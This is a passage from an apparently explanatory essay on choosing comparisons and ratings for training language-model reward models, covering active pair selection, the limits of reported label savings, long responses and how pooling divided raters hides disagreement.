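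Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use this structure to choose batches of comparisons. For each pair they multiply p(1 − p), the information in a logistic comparison, by the outer product of the difference in features. They then look for the batch whose summed matrix has the largest determinant, which favours pairs whose outcomes are hard to predict and whose feature differences vary across the batch. They tested eight selection rules with two datasets and three language models. This rule and a version that takes past answers into account performed best and most consistently.

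Shen and colleagues also found that comparing responses to different prompts made labelling more efficient. If people compare only responses to the same prompt, only the shared features connect the prompts, much as only ratings connected the separate groups of photographs in the age experiment. However, people may not be able to say whether a good poem is better than a good tax summary.

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, chose pairs about which their model was uncertain while also varying the prompts. This reduced the number of labels needed by 33% to 68% on two datasets of human preferences.

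*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports a much larger reduction, matching the results of 200,000 comparisons with fewer than 20,000. Its reward model has 100 small networks attached, which start from different random weights and so disagree where data are scarce. The language model writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the learner picks the pair on which the networks disagree most about the chance that one response beats the other. This roughly follows the information-gain rule. In one example, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

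Choosing pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The baseline collected all its comparisons on responses from the original model, then trained once. The new method updated the language model after every 64 comparisons, so later comparisons were between better responses, and that change alone produced a large improvement. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, by extending the baseline's curve from 200,000 comparisons, where the data end, to a billion, 5,000 times as many.

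In the experiment, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, rather than people, made the choices and graded the results. Its choices followed the Bradley-Terry model that the learner assumed. Real annotators would be less consistent, so the saving could be smaller with them. None of these three methods chooses between a comparison and a rating, so their savings show the value of picking good pairs but not which format to use.

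### Long texts and divided raters

The calculations from small Gaussian-process studies also apply to long texts, because they depend only on how noisy each answer is and how much it costs, but the measured noise and costs do not apply. People compared circles and piano notes more accurately than they scored them, but those items take seconds to perceive and differ in only one respect. Two long responses can differ in accuracy, tone and completeness, and a reader may miss an important error whether comparing or rating them.

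Reading time also affects which judgments a developer should ask for. Suppose each response takes two minutes to read and each judgment takes 15 seconds. Comparing two responses then takes 4.25 minutes, and adding a rating for each brings the total to 4.75 minutes, only 12% more. Asking for just one format would waste reading time, and Wang and colleagues' annotators gave both. But all three judgments depend on the same reading, so if the annotator overlooks a mistake in a response, both its rating and the comparison are distorted. A joint model that treats the judgments as independent will therefore be overconfident.

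When responses are too long or technical for a person to compare reliably, Asghari and colleagues suggest that an AI system could explain why one is better and the person could check the explanation. The person would then answer a direct question about an argument instead of making a difficult comparison, though a persuasive explanation could mislead them.

Disagreement between raters is harder to fix. Many small studies fit one function to one person, while a reward model usually pools answers from many people. Suppose 60% of users always prefer short responses and 40% always prefer long ones. A Bradley-Terry model scores short responses 0.41 higher, just as it would if every user preferred them 60% of the time. More comparisons reduce the uncertainty in that difference. A learner that treats the split as noise will therefore soon stop selecting comparisons that test length, even though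 any particular user's preference is still unknown.

Ratings can at least reveal such a split. One request in the harmfulness dataset, about covertly favouring job applicants from prestigious universities, received ratings across the whole range from 0 to 100, with an average of 51. Reporting only the average would hide the split as thoroughly as pooling comparisons does.

Cleaning the data can remove real differences in preference altogether. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar answers for each pair, then dropped pairs where those three still differed widely or gave no clear winner. Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Some of the discarded answers were surely careless, but others may have come from people who read both responses properly and wanted something different.
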